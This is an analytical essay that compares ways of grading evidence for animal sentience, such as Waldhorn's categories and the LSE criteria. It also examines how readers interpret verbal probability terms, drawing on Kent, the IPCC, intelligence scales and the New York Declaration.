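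Expert opinion can still be informative, because specialists may know unpublished results or notice flaws that an outsider would miss, and Waldhorn was open about being an outsider. But separate signs of agreement can have a common origin. Waldhorn cites a 2005 report by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) as one of the sources for the list of necessary features, and again as an authority in favour of protecting decapods. For octopuses, Waldhorn mentions that a European Union directive on laboratory animals covers them. The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission's *Ascribing sentience to animals* says the EU included cephalopods mainly because a scientific panel recommended it, and EFSA's panel had recommended this in 2005.

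"Probably no" covers both animals researchers have neglected and animals they have studied but found little evidence of consciousness in. Waldhorn reports that there is little research on earthworms because people don't usually consider them sentient. *C. elegans* is among the most closely studied animals, and its reactions are simple and stereotyped. Moon jellyfish lack a central nervous system, but researchers haven't tested them for many other markers. A good new experiment could easily change the earthworm's category, but would be less likely to change that of *C. elegans*.

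Waldhorn also treats gaps in the evidence differently between categories. For ants, spiders and cockroaches, Waldhorn warns against mistaking limited evidence about the nervous system for evidence of absence. But for the animals in "probably no", very limited evidence of the necessary features "reduces in a significant manner the likelihood that these animals are sentient". Indirect research partly justifies the difference, since it suggests that some of these animals lack some of the features. For earthworms, though, the reasoning may be circular, because people doubt that they are sentient, so few researchers study them, and the shortage of studies then supports the doubt.

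### From the 1991 criteria to the LSE list

In 1991 a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published seven criteria for animal pain, including receptors for harmful stimuli, nerve pathways to higher brain centres, and an ability to learn from painful events. EFSA's animal welfare panel applied them in 2005 when advising whether any invertebrates or foetuses could experience pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm. The panel concluded that some invertebrates could, and that foetuses could late in development. It put cephalopods, decapods and cyclostomes (the group that includes lampreys) in the same category as the animals that EU law already protected.

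A category of this kind doesn't show how good the evidence was for each criterion. According to the Scottish Animal Welfare Commission's summary, the panel included cephalopods partly because they have nociceptors in their skin. *Cephalopods in neuroscience*, a later review, describes the evidence for cephalopod nociceptors at that time as largely circumstantial. Later experiments did find such receptors in squid, but the category alone didn't show that this part of the panel's case had been weak.

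In their 2021 review, Birch and colleagues kept the general approach but rewrote the list of criteria and attached a confidence level to each. They thought some of the 1991 criteria were too narrow and others too easy to satisfy. One required opioid receptors, but an invertebrate might regulate pain with other substances. Another required a response "functionally similar to the human response", which a reflex could satisfy. Persistent reactions to harm could satisfy a third, but they may only be sensitisation, in which repeated exposure strengthens a response. Even jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, show sensitisation.

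The eight replacement criteria are:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Its own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers, change its response to harmful stimuli as they would if they were relieving pain or distress.
5. It makes motivational trade-offs flexible enough to suggest that it weighs harm and reward on a common scale.
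6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending or guarding a wound, in a way that probably requires it to represent where the injury is.
7. It learns by association about harmful stimuli, which takes more than habituation or sensitisation.
8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for example by learning to take the drug, preferring the place where it gets the drug, or choosing the drug over food.

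### The counting rule

Only criteria that the reviewers are highly or very highly confident an animal satisfies count towards its total. The totals correspond to five verdicts.

| Criteria satisfied | Verdict on sentience | Advice that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong evidence | The animals clearly merit welfare protection; further research into their sentience is not urgent |
| 5–6 | Strong evidence | Welfare law should treat them as sentient; further research is advisable if the other criteria are uncertain |
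| 3–4 | Substantial evidence | Further research is strongly advisable if the other criteria are uncertain; legal protection may still be reasonable, for instance if close relatives have stronger evidence |
| 2 | Some evidence | Nobody should rule sentience out; further research may help if the other criteria are uncertain |
| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely | "Unknown" if the other criteria are uncertain; "unlikely" if good research shows that the animals fail them |

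Birch and colleagues call this a rule of thumb and expect assessors to look at the details of each case. They would be more cautious, for instance, about an animal that satisfies criterion 4 or 8 in more than one way. They also pool evidence from related species, because most species would otherwise end up in the bottom row. In 2021 the rule gave these results:

| Group | Criteria satisfied | Verdict |
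|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | All except 5 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Squid | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | Substantial |
| Crayfish and closely related lobsters | 1, 2, 4 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | Some |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |
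| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown |

*Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, published a year later, kept the same totals for true crabs, hermit crabs and crayfish, but the totals for cephalopods have changed. The published abstract of *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026) gives octopuses and cuttlefish six criteria each and squid five. An earlier manuscript of the article still gave cuttlefish and squid four each, and it gave octopuses seven in the abstract but six in the discussion.

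The pain-relief experiment on octopuses was missing a control group, so they were not credited with criterion 8 and their evidence was rated "strong" rather than "very strong". *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026), which includes the experiment in a comparison of different kinds of nervous system, still treats the missing control group as a concern.

Meeting five criteria counts as "strong evidence" under the 2021 rule, but the published abstract calls the evidence for squid "substantial". The reviewers may have used the discretion a rule of thumb allows, or they may have changed the rule. Either way, readers can't infer the number of criteria met from the verdict alone.

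### Insects under the same rule

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects, the only ones with enough research to assess, and graded adults and juveniles separately. Adult flies and mosquitoes satisfied six criteria, as did adult cockroaches and termites, which counts as strong evidence for pain. Except for beetles, which satisfied fewer, adults of the other orders satisfied three or four, which counts as substantial evidence. Juvenile flies and juvenile cockroaches also satisfied three or four.

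These results reverse part of Waldhorn's ranking, which put honey bees a category above cockroaches. Honey bees belong to the same order as ants and wasps, which satisfied three or four criteria, and Gibbons and colleagues found more evidence for cockroaches. New research may account for some of the difference, and evidence from termites, which belong to the same order as cockroaches, may have raised the cockroaches' result. Waldhorn also counted communication and social behaviour in bees' favour, but neither is among the eight LSE criteria, which concentrate on pain. Bees could therefore be more likely than cockroaches to be conscious even though there is less evidence that they feel pain.

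Comparisons between LSE-style reviews need similar care. On the latest figures, octopuses and cockroaches both satisfy six criteria. But the octopus total comes from a 2026 review that tightened the criterion on learning and gave the pain-relief experiment a lower grade, whereas the cockroach total comes from 2022, and nobody has regraded the insects to the newer standard. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) revisits the insect results and summarises the framework as "the more criteria fulfilled, the higher the likelihood" of pain. That holds for a single animal when nothing else changes, since each criterion met strengthens the case. But an animal that meets five criteria isn't necessarily more likely to feel pain than a different animal that meets four.

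### Weights and overlaps

The LSE rule gives every criterion one point, although the reviewers don't think the criteria are equally important. Birch and colleagues find a demonstrated preference for pain relief particularly compelling, but think nociceptors could only ever be a small part of the case. They decided against numerical weights because any weights would be partly arbitrary, but weighting the criteria equally is also a choice.

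The rule could place two animals in the same verbal category even if their probabilities of sentience differ widely. In an invented example, one animal satisfies the first three criteria, with likelihood ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.5, and another makes trade-offs, tends its wounds and seeks pain relief, with ratios of 3, 2 and 6. Both have "substantial evidence" of sentience under the rule, but if the findings for each animal are independent, they raise a prior of 1/6 to about 35% for the first animal and 88% for the second.

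The criteria also overlap. An animal can't have pathways from its nociceptors to integrative brain regions unless it has both nociceptors and integrative brain regions, so anyone highly confident that it satisfies criterion 3 must be at least as confident about criteria 1 and 2. A single anatomical finding can therefore earn three points, enough for "substantial evidence" without any behavioral data. Squid got three of their four points in 2021 from these criteria. Once someone knows that the pathway exists, learning that both ends of it exist adds no information, so the extra two points have likelihood ratios of 1.

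Nicola Clayton, a psychologist at Cambridge who wrote the foreword to the 2021 review, asked whether some criteria tend to be met together, such as the two that involve painkillers. An injured animal that learns to prefer a place where it gets an anaesthetic has also shown that the anaesthetic changes its behaviour. Schnell and colleagues treat the octopus experiment on pain relief as relevant to criteria 4, 5 and 8, so a flaw in it could weaken the case on several criteria at once. The experiment had only seven or eight animals in each group.

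The reviewers took steps to avoid double counting. An influential earlier list by Lynne Sneddon and colleagues had separate entries for taking painkillers voluntarily and for accepting a disadvantage to get them. The LSE list treats these as two ways of satisfying criterion 8. The reviewers also left out bodily stress responses, because these responses and pain can each occur without the other.

Waldhorn's categories allow for unequal weights, because the assessor judges the evidence as a whole, but the assessor can still count the same finding twice. For example, avoiding a harmful stimulus long after encountering it appears both among the necessary features and among the signs of memory. An assessor might notice the repetition and count the finding once, but readers can't check whether they did.

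### Repeatability and neglected animals

A category based on a count is easier to check than one based on an overall impression, because anyone can add up the published high grades and look up the matching category. Clayton's foreword, for example, lists caridean shrimps among the groups with substantial evidence, but by the review's own grades they meet only two criteria, which amounts to "some evidence". A similar mistake would be hard to catch in Waldhorn's scheme, where the boundaries depend on whether evidence is "abundant" or "important".

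The grades are a matter of judgement, and the thresholds can magnify small disagreements. True crabs meet exactly the five criteria needed for "strong evidence". Suppose a second team of reviewers had a 10% chance of grading each of the five below "high", independently of the others, and never raised any of the other three. True crabs would then still qualify only 59% of the time. The cephalopod totals suggest that such changes happen even within one team. Cuttlefish went from four criteria to six between the manuscript and the published abstract, although the manuscript already covered research up to 2024.

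Thresholds also discard information. A medium grade adds nothing to the total, the same as no research, so an animal with medium confidence on all eight criteria would score zero. Waldhorn's method would give that animal some credit for broad but imperfect evidence.

Both methods are biased against animals that have been studied little. Suppose two species would both satisfy all eight criteria if tested properly, but researchers have properly tested 90% of the criteria in one and 25% in the other. The expected totals are about seven and two, so the first species gets "very strong evidence" and the second gets "some evidence". Beetles are probably a real example. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, so the low total for beetles reflects gaps in the research. Waldhorn's scheme has a further bias, because scientists are unlikely to agree that an animal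 is conscious if hardly anyone has studied it.

To limit the practical harm, Birch and colleagues recommended that UK law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, including nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, which had satisfied only one criterion each. Parliament recognised cephalopods and decapods in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* acknowledges that scientists continued to disagree. The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission, using its own criteria, also supported treating cephalopods as sentient, and it didn't give nautiluses a separate verdict. In both cases, the neglected animals were included because of their better-studied relatives.

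The bottom row of the LSE rule improves on Waldhorn's "probably no" because it separates animals that nobody has studied from animals that have failed good tests. But it covers only animals for which every criterion is uncertain and animals that have failed every criterion. A jellyfish has no central nervous system, so it presumably fails the criteria on integrative brain regions and on pathways to those regions, but nobody seems to have tested whether it values pain relief. The rule therefore doesn't specify whether a jellyfish's sentience is "unknown" or "unlikely".

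## How people understand probability words

Someone who reads "possibly yes" beside a species' name has to guess how probable the assessor thought it was that the species is conscious. Even people who have agreed on a phrase can disagree about what it means. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Sherman Kent, 1964) describes a case from the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which Kent helped to found. In March 1951 the office issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose colleagues had also taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

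Kent blamed the word "possibility". In its broad sense, anything that is neither certain nor ruled out is possible. In everyday speech, "possible" can also mean a fairly low chance, perhaps below 40%, 30% or 20%. Kent wanted analysts to keep to the broad sense, use the word only when they could not estimate the odds, and never modify it with "serious" or "distinct". For odds they could estimate, Kent and a colleague drew up a short scale, in which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "probably not" meant about 30%, give or take 10. Some colleagues laughed at the scale or attacked it, and Kent gave up hope of a fixed vocabulary. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for what seemed the most likely function of a building, which was close to Kent's "probable".

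Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. This is a problem for Daniela Waldhorn's six categories, because the middle two, where the evidence is hardest to judge, both use "possibly".

### How far readers disagree

Later research supports Kent's suspicion of the word "possible". Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average meanings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, mostly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly between studies, but "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different people.

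Mosteller and Youtz also found a rough rule for modifiers. Adding "very" halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means 85%. A negative prefix moves the word to the other end and halves the distance there, so "unlikely" means 15%, not 30%. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, by Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, similarly found that most positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. Taken literally, Waldhorn's "probably no" negates consciousness rather than the probability word, so if "probably" means 70%, the chance of consciousness is 30%. A reader who treats "probably no" as a synonym for "improbable", as Kent did, might halve that to 15%.

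People can differ widely in how they interpret the same probability term, even when averages are similar. The systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* covers 24 studies in which people put numbers on verbal terms. "Very likely" averaged 84% and "rare" averaged 10%, but interpretations varied widely both between and within studies.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a numerical meaning for each of its probability terms, which makes its reports a good test case for psychologists. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the panel intended, with a lowest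 and a highest value. The panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers took it to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate was 86% for "very likely", 67% for "likely", and 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Of these volunteers, 64% put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order.

The results for low-probability words may exaggerate the confusion. Budescu and colleagues had reworded some sentences to balance the design. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained "not", as in the statement that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. A volunteer who lost track of the double negative could easily have given a high number.

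But a much larger survey from 2014 gave the same general result. It gathered almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, and in every sample people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Translation may add to the problem. *Lost in translation* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's definitions and more varied.

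Part of this shift towards 50% depends on which definitions researchers compare people's estimates with. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the scale that US intelligence agencies use, in which "likely" means 55% to 80%. Their participants' average best estimates for "likely" were 73% and 75% in two tasks, which are above the middle of the US range but below the middle of the IPCC's, which starts at 66%. The shift did appear at the extremes of the US scale. Averaging produces some of it, because large errors about a word that means nearly 0% can only be upwards. If nine readers take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and a tenth misreads the sentence and answers 95%, the average is 14%.

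Misreading a probability word can distort an estimate more at the low end of the scale than at the high end. Suppose an assessor writes "very unlikely" to mean 5%, but readers take it to mean 17%. Multiplying 17% by the number of animals then gives more than three times as many expected conscious animals as the assessor intended. If readers take "very likely" to mean 86% when the assessor meant 95%, the expected number falls by only about a tenth.

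*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that each person interprets probability words fairly consistently, but that interpretations differ between people. In some of the studies it reviews, even one person's interpretation depended on context, including how common they thought the event was. A reader might therefore take "possibly" to mean 40% for an octopus and 10% for an ant, because they already thought ants were unlikely to be conscious. If the reader then combines the 10% with a low prior for ants, they count that prior twice.

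### Membership functions

A reader who takes "likely" to mean 70% may also find it a fair description of 60% or 80%, and a poor one of 45%. A single best estimate doesn't show this vagueness, but a membership function does. It gives each probability from 0% to 100% a number from 0, if the word does not fit at all, to 1, if it fits perfectly. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, found that these functions differed greatly between people but were stable for each person, and that they predicted the same people's judgements in a separate task.

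Researchers can measure the function directly. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, could replace a phrase such as "very likely". A quicker method is to ask for the lowest, best and highest values and join them with straight lines to form a triangle.

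"Possibly" was not among the analysts' phrases, but Kent's discussion suggests what its functions might look like. In this invented example, Reader A uses the word for a fairly low chance (lowest 10%, best 30%, highest 60%). Reader B uses it for a roughly even chance (lowest 30%, best 50%, highest 70%). Reader C uses it in Kent's broad sense, so it fits every probability from 0% to 100% equally well.

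| Probability | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

These numbers rate how well "possibly" describes each probability, and are not credences. Reader A's 0.50 beside 20% means that Reader A finds "possibly" a middling description of a 20% chance. The average rating peaks at 50%, which Reader A considers a poor fit, so a codebook based on the average would still mislead Reader A.

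Researchers turn membership functions into a codebook by averaging them for each word and putting the boundary between neighbouring words where the two averages cross. Ho and colleagues did this with answers from more than 300 Americans for the four most common IPCC terms. "Very likely" was 75% to 100%, "likely" 40% to 75%, "unlikely" 15% to 40% and "very unlikely" 0% to 15%. They then checked these ranges against how British and Australian participants had interpreted the IPCC's sentences. Between 45% and 50% of those participants' best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's own. Some of the improvement must come from width, since a 25-point range for "very likely" is easier to hit than the IPCC's 10-point range.

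In the three entries for fruit flies, Waldhorn wrote "probably yes" and Peter Hurford gave 30%. Reagan and colleagues found that people use "probable" and "likely" as synonyms. Even with only four words to cover the whole scale, "likely" extended no lower than 40%, so loose everyday use of "probably" does not explain the gap very well.

### Printing the range beside the word

The simplest remedy is to define the words, but readers often don't look up the definitions. Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned 924 people, about half of them Australian, to four versions of eight statements from US intelligence reports. The first group saw only the words. The second could click on a link to the official table of ranges, and the third could see the range by holding the mouse over the word. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Participants gave the lowest, best and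 highest probabilities they thought the reports' writers had in mind.

The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the span the two ranges cover together. For example, if a participant answers 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover, an overlap of 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
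|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked on it. Those who did looked up about two of the eight statements on average, and their overlap was still only 44%. This suggests that a table of definitions at the front of a review won't help most readers much, even those who know it is there.

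Printing numerical ranges in brackets also helped people interpret climate statements. In the 2009 experiment, this moved the median for "very unlikely" from 33% to 17%, and for "very likely" from 86% to 90%. Budescu reports that in the 2014 survey it also made the words' meanings more similar across languages. But even with the panel's ranges in the sentence, 41% of the best estimates in the 2009 experiment fell outside them. People may not fully accept that "very unlikely" means less than 10% just because a codebook defines it that way.

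Readers respond to the width of the range. When Budescu and colleagues gave some volunteers narrower ranges within the official ones, the volunteers' own ranges for "likely" shrank from 32 points to 19. The researchers recommend narrowing a range when the evidence allows it. For animals, an assessor could write "probably conscious (60–90%)" for a little-studied species and "probably conscious (70–80%)" for a well-studied one.

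The order of the word and the number may matter as well. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes an experiment that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the end of the range of possibilities. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one.

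### "Possibly yes" and "possibly no"

Two phrases can express the same probability but make readers think about opposite outcomes, a property psychologists call directionality. "There is a small possibility of a flood" makes people think about why a flood might happen, while "a flood is unlikely" makes them think about why it might not.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on the effect, with 4,150 participants. In one of them, 481 UK residents saw either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". The average probability was 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". Yet 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not occur, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility".

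The wording also affected how people judged the science. When a scientist in an imagined discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% of participants thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Participants also looked at a graph of sea-level projections and chose a rise that fitted the phrase. For "unlikely", 60% chose a value that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Many people seem to use "unlikely" for things they don't expect to happen at all. Kent had similarly warned that calling an important 30% chance "improbable" would sound much more negative than the writer intended.

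If these results carry over to animals, an assessor with a credence of 20% that sea hares are conscious can influence readers by choosing between "unlikely to be conscious" and "a small possibility of consciousness". Giving only the number is not neutral either. In another experiment, with 802 people, Juanchich and colleagues found that "10–33% probability" directed attention to the event happening, as "a small probability" did, while a statement that warming was likely not to reach 3 °C directed attention to the event not happening. The four wordings produced no detectable difference in how concerned people felt, so changes in attention may not always change attitudes. In a further experiment, however, people were more concerned about a temperature projection when its wording was positive.

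"Possibly yes" and "possibly no" are especially hard to interpret. Waldhorn ranks "possibly yes" higher, but the word "possibly" alone doesn't imply that ranking. To Reader A, "possibly yes" suggests a 30% chance that an animal is conscious. If Reader A takes "possibly no" just as literally, it suggests a 30% chance that the animal is not conscious, and so a 70% chance that it is, which reverses Waldhorn's ranking. Reader B takes both phrases to mean 50%, and Reader C takes both to be true of every animal whose consciousness is uncertain.

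Instead, readers presumably take "yes" or "no" as the assessor's leaning and "possibly" as a sign that the leaning is weak. On that reading, the categories meet at around 50%. An ant at 52% and a sea hare at 48% would then get labels that draw attention to opposite outcomes, even though they differ by only four points. An assessor could avoid this by wording the whole scale in one direction, from "a very small chance of consciousness" to "a very high chance", but low credences would then sound more like warnings.

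### Where official codebooks disagree

Several organisations have tried to standardise probability words by assigning them numerical ranges. The table compares the IPCC's scale, the US intelligence scale, the scale in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and an older scale from the UK's Defence Intelligence that Ho and colleagues reproduce. The terms differ slightly between scales, so each row groups near-synonyms.

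| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence (2025) | UK Defence Intelligence (older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually or almost certain | over 99% | 95–99% | 95% to under 100% | over 90% |
| Very or highly likely | over 90% | 80–95% | 80–90% | 75–85% |
| Likely | over 66% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 55–70% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% | no term | no term |
| Realistic possibility | no term | no term | 40% to under 50% | 25–50% |
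| Unlikely | under 33% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 15–20% |
| Very or highly unlikely | under 10% | 5–20% | 10–20% | under 10% |
| Remote or exceptionally unlikely | under 1% | 1–5% | above 0% to 5% | under 10% |

A probability of 60% is "likely" on the current US and UK intelligence scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. A probability of 42% is "unlikely" on the US scale, "a realistic possibility" on the UK scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The US and UK terms for 42% also have opposite directionality, so "unlikely" would probably make readers think about the event not happening, and "a realistic possibility" about it happening.

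The scales also differ in structure. The IPCC's ranges overlap, because anything above 90% is also above 66%, so "likely" does not strictly rule out "very likely". The US ranges meet end to end. The UK's have gaps, such as the one between 35% and 40%, and no term covers exactly 50%. The UK figures are approximate, so an analyst whose estimate falls in a gap presumably has to round it. A 50% estimate that a species is conscious, for example, would have to become either "a realistic possibility" or "likely".

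The UK scheme is more careful than most verdicts about animals in that analysts rate their confidence separately from the probability. They rate it as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Under such a scheme, moon jellyfish and *C. elegans* could share a probability term but get different confidence ratings. The *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, which apply to UK intelligence analysis, also require analysts to explain the meaning of any probability words they use from outside the scheme.

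### "At least a realistic possibility"

The best-known recent statement on animal consciousness uses "realistic possibility", a phrase from the UK scale. The philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in 2024 after discussions with 39 scholars. The text, which Andrews gives in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, states that there is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to other mammals and birds. It also states that the evidence indicates "at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience" in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at minimum cephalopods, decapods and insects. When such a possibility exists, according to the declaration, ignoring it in decisions that affect the animal is irresponsible.

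A UK intelligence analyst applying the official scale would read "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in insects as a probability of at least 40%. The scale defines "realistic possibility" as 40% to 50%, and "at least" removes the upper limit. On the older Defence Intelligence scale, the minimum would be 25%. Kent would presumably have objected to the wording, because "realistic" modifies "possibility" just as "serious" did in 1951.

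*Background to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (Andrews, Birch and colleagues, 2024) supports none of these readings and gives no number. It describes the chance as high enough to warrant further research and serious consideration of the animals' welfare. This defines the phrase by what people should do, so its numerical meaning depends on how high a chance the reader thinks would justify those actions. Someone who would take precautions at a 2% chance could accept the sentence with a credence of 3% for insects, while someone who would wait for 30% would need a credence of at least 30%. Both could sign the declaration, and so could someone who is 90% sure.

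The claim changes easily in paraphrase. *Announcing The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* has "a realistic chance of being conscious", which omits "at least". Animal Ethics, in *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness stresses the ethical implications*, describes the animals as "likely conscious", which raises the claim to more than 50% on any of the scales in the table. Andrews is more cautious, and explains that the conclusion is that the question deserves research and the animals deserve precautions, not that insects are obviously conscious. A critic in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, nevertheless considered the declaration's claims a "broad overstatement". Since "realistic" has no agreed value, that critic and a signatory might disagree about the evidence, or might hold similar credences and disagree about whether the word describes them.

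The contrast with mammals and birds can also mislead readers. "Strong scientific support" describes the strength of evidence, while "realistic possibility" describes a chance, so the two phrases are not points on the same scale.

The event itself is somewhat ambiguous, and Budescu and colleagues advise authors to remove such ambiguity before attaching a probability. In the background document, "consciousness" covers any subjective experience, including sights and smells, so a reader who takes the declaration to be about pain will apply the probability to a narrower claim. The phrase "in all vertebrates and many invertebrates" presumably means that each group has a realistic chance of being conscious, but it could also mean a realistic chance that all of them are, which is a much stronger claim. If five groups each had a 40% chance, and the chances were independent, the probability that all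 five were conscious would be only about 1%. In practice the chances are connected, because evidence about what consciousness requires bears on several groups at once, so the probability would be higher, though no more than 40%.

Printing a number would have removed much of this uncertainty, but some people might not have signed. Andrews explains that the organisers chose a declaration over a review paper because it could show broad agreement, and people with very different credences can agree to "at least a realistic possibility". Kent's board had agreed to "a serious possibility" in the same way. The organisers could have kept the sentence and published each signatory's own probability beside it, so that readers could see how widely those probabilities varied.

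## Giving the bands numerical ranges: the animal estimates

Rethink Priorities needed numerical probabilities of sentience for its Moral Weight Project, which ran from 2021 to 2023 and compared how intensely humans and farmed animals can feel pleasure and pain. An animal that isn't conscious feels neither, so the project multiplied its estimate for each animal by the probability that the animal is sentient. Laura Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* supplied those probabilities for 18 taxa. Duffy gave each of Waldhorn's six categories a numerical range, combined the ranges with the figures from Davis and Hurford to form a prior for each taxon, and adjusted the prior using graded markers.

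Duffy uses "sentient" and "conscious" interchangeably, and the 2019 figures behind the priors were about consciousness in general. If some of these animals have only neutral experiences, the resulting probabilities are too high to use when comparing pleasure and pain.

| Waldhorn's category | Duffy's range | Midpoint | Midpoint if the steps were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very probably yes | 0.9–1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
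| Probably yes | 0.65–0.9 | 0.775 | 0.77 |
| Possibly yes | 0.5–0.65 | 0.575 | 0.59 |
| Possibly no | 0.35–0.5 | 0.425 | 0.41 |
| Probably no | 0.1–0.35 | 0.225 | 0.23 |
| Very probably no | 0–0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In practice, Duffy's conversion treats neighbouring categories as about equally far apart, which Waldhorn had declined to assume. The ranges have different widths, which seems to respect Waldhorn's warning that the distances need not be equal, but their midpoints are almost evenly spaced. Numbering the categories from 1 to 6 and spreading them evenly between 5% and 95% gives the figures in the last column, which never differ from Duffy's midpoints by more than 1.5 percentage points.

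### Where the cut-offs come from

Duffy lists the ranges in a footnote and doesn't derive them. They are symmetrical around 50%, so a claim falls in the "probably no" range exactly when its opposite falls in the "probably yes" range. This is the literal reading of "probably no", and a reader who took it to mean "improbable" would choose a lower range.

Existing codebooks for probability words give the cut-offs some support. Kent's "probable" meant about 63% to 87%, close to Duffy's 65% to 90% for "probably yes", and the IPCC also starts "very likely" at 90%. But these codebooks define words that express probabilities, whereas Waldhorn defined the categories by kinds of evidence, and the description of "probably yes" doesn't imply a probability of at least 65%.

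Hurford's figures suggest much lower ranges. Duffy's midpoints are 77.5% for fruit flies, 42.5% for sea hares and 22.5% for *C. elegans*, while Hurford's figures are 30%, 5% and less than 2%. Perhaps Waldhorn was that much more confident than Hurford. But if the two largely agreed and Waldhorn's words described the evidence, converting those words to numbers created most of the difference.

The cut-offs have a large effect on the results, because Duffy gave Waldhorn's converted judgement a third of the weight in each prior. For *C. elegans*, that judgement was 22.5%, so it contributes 7.5 percentage points of the 7.8% mean prior. Nearly all of the prior therefore depends on the phrase "probably no" and the decision to start its range at 10%. If "probably no" had meant 0% to 5%, the mean prior would have been about 1%. The person who set the ranges has since called the "probably no" range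 an off-the-cuff judgement, and considers a lower figure more appropriate for the worm.

The mean prior for fruit flies is 42.5%. If Duffy had used Hurford's 30% for Waldhorn's "probably yes", the mean would have been about 27%.

### The shape of the lowest band

A range doesn't show which probabilities inside it are more plausible, so Duffy simulated each range with a normal distribution (a bell curve), clipped at 0 and 1. The published percentiles are consistent with the ends of each range being the 5th and 95th percentiles of the curve. About a tenth of the draws for "probably no" would then fall outside 10% to 35%.

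In the middle of the scale, the choice of distribution hardly matters. A uniform distribution, which treats every value in the range as equally plausible, has the same mean of 22.5% for "probably no". The choice matters more for "very probably no", because its range goes down to zero, so the table compares three distributions for that band. The beta distribution, which is confined to a fixed interval, is scaled here to run from 0 to 0.1. Its parameters, 1/3 and 1, concentrate the probability near zero.

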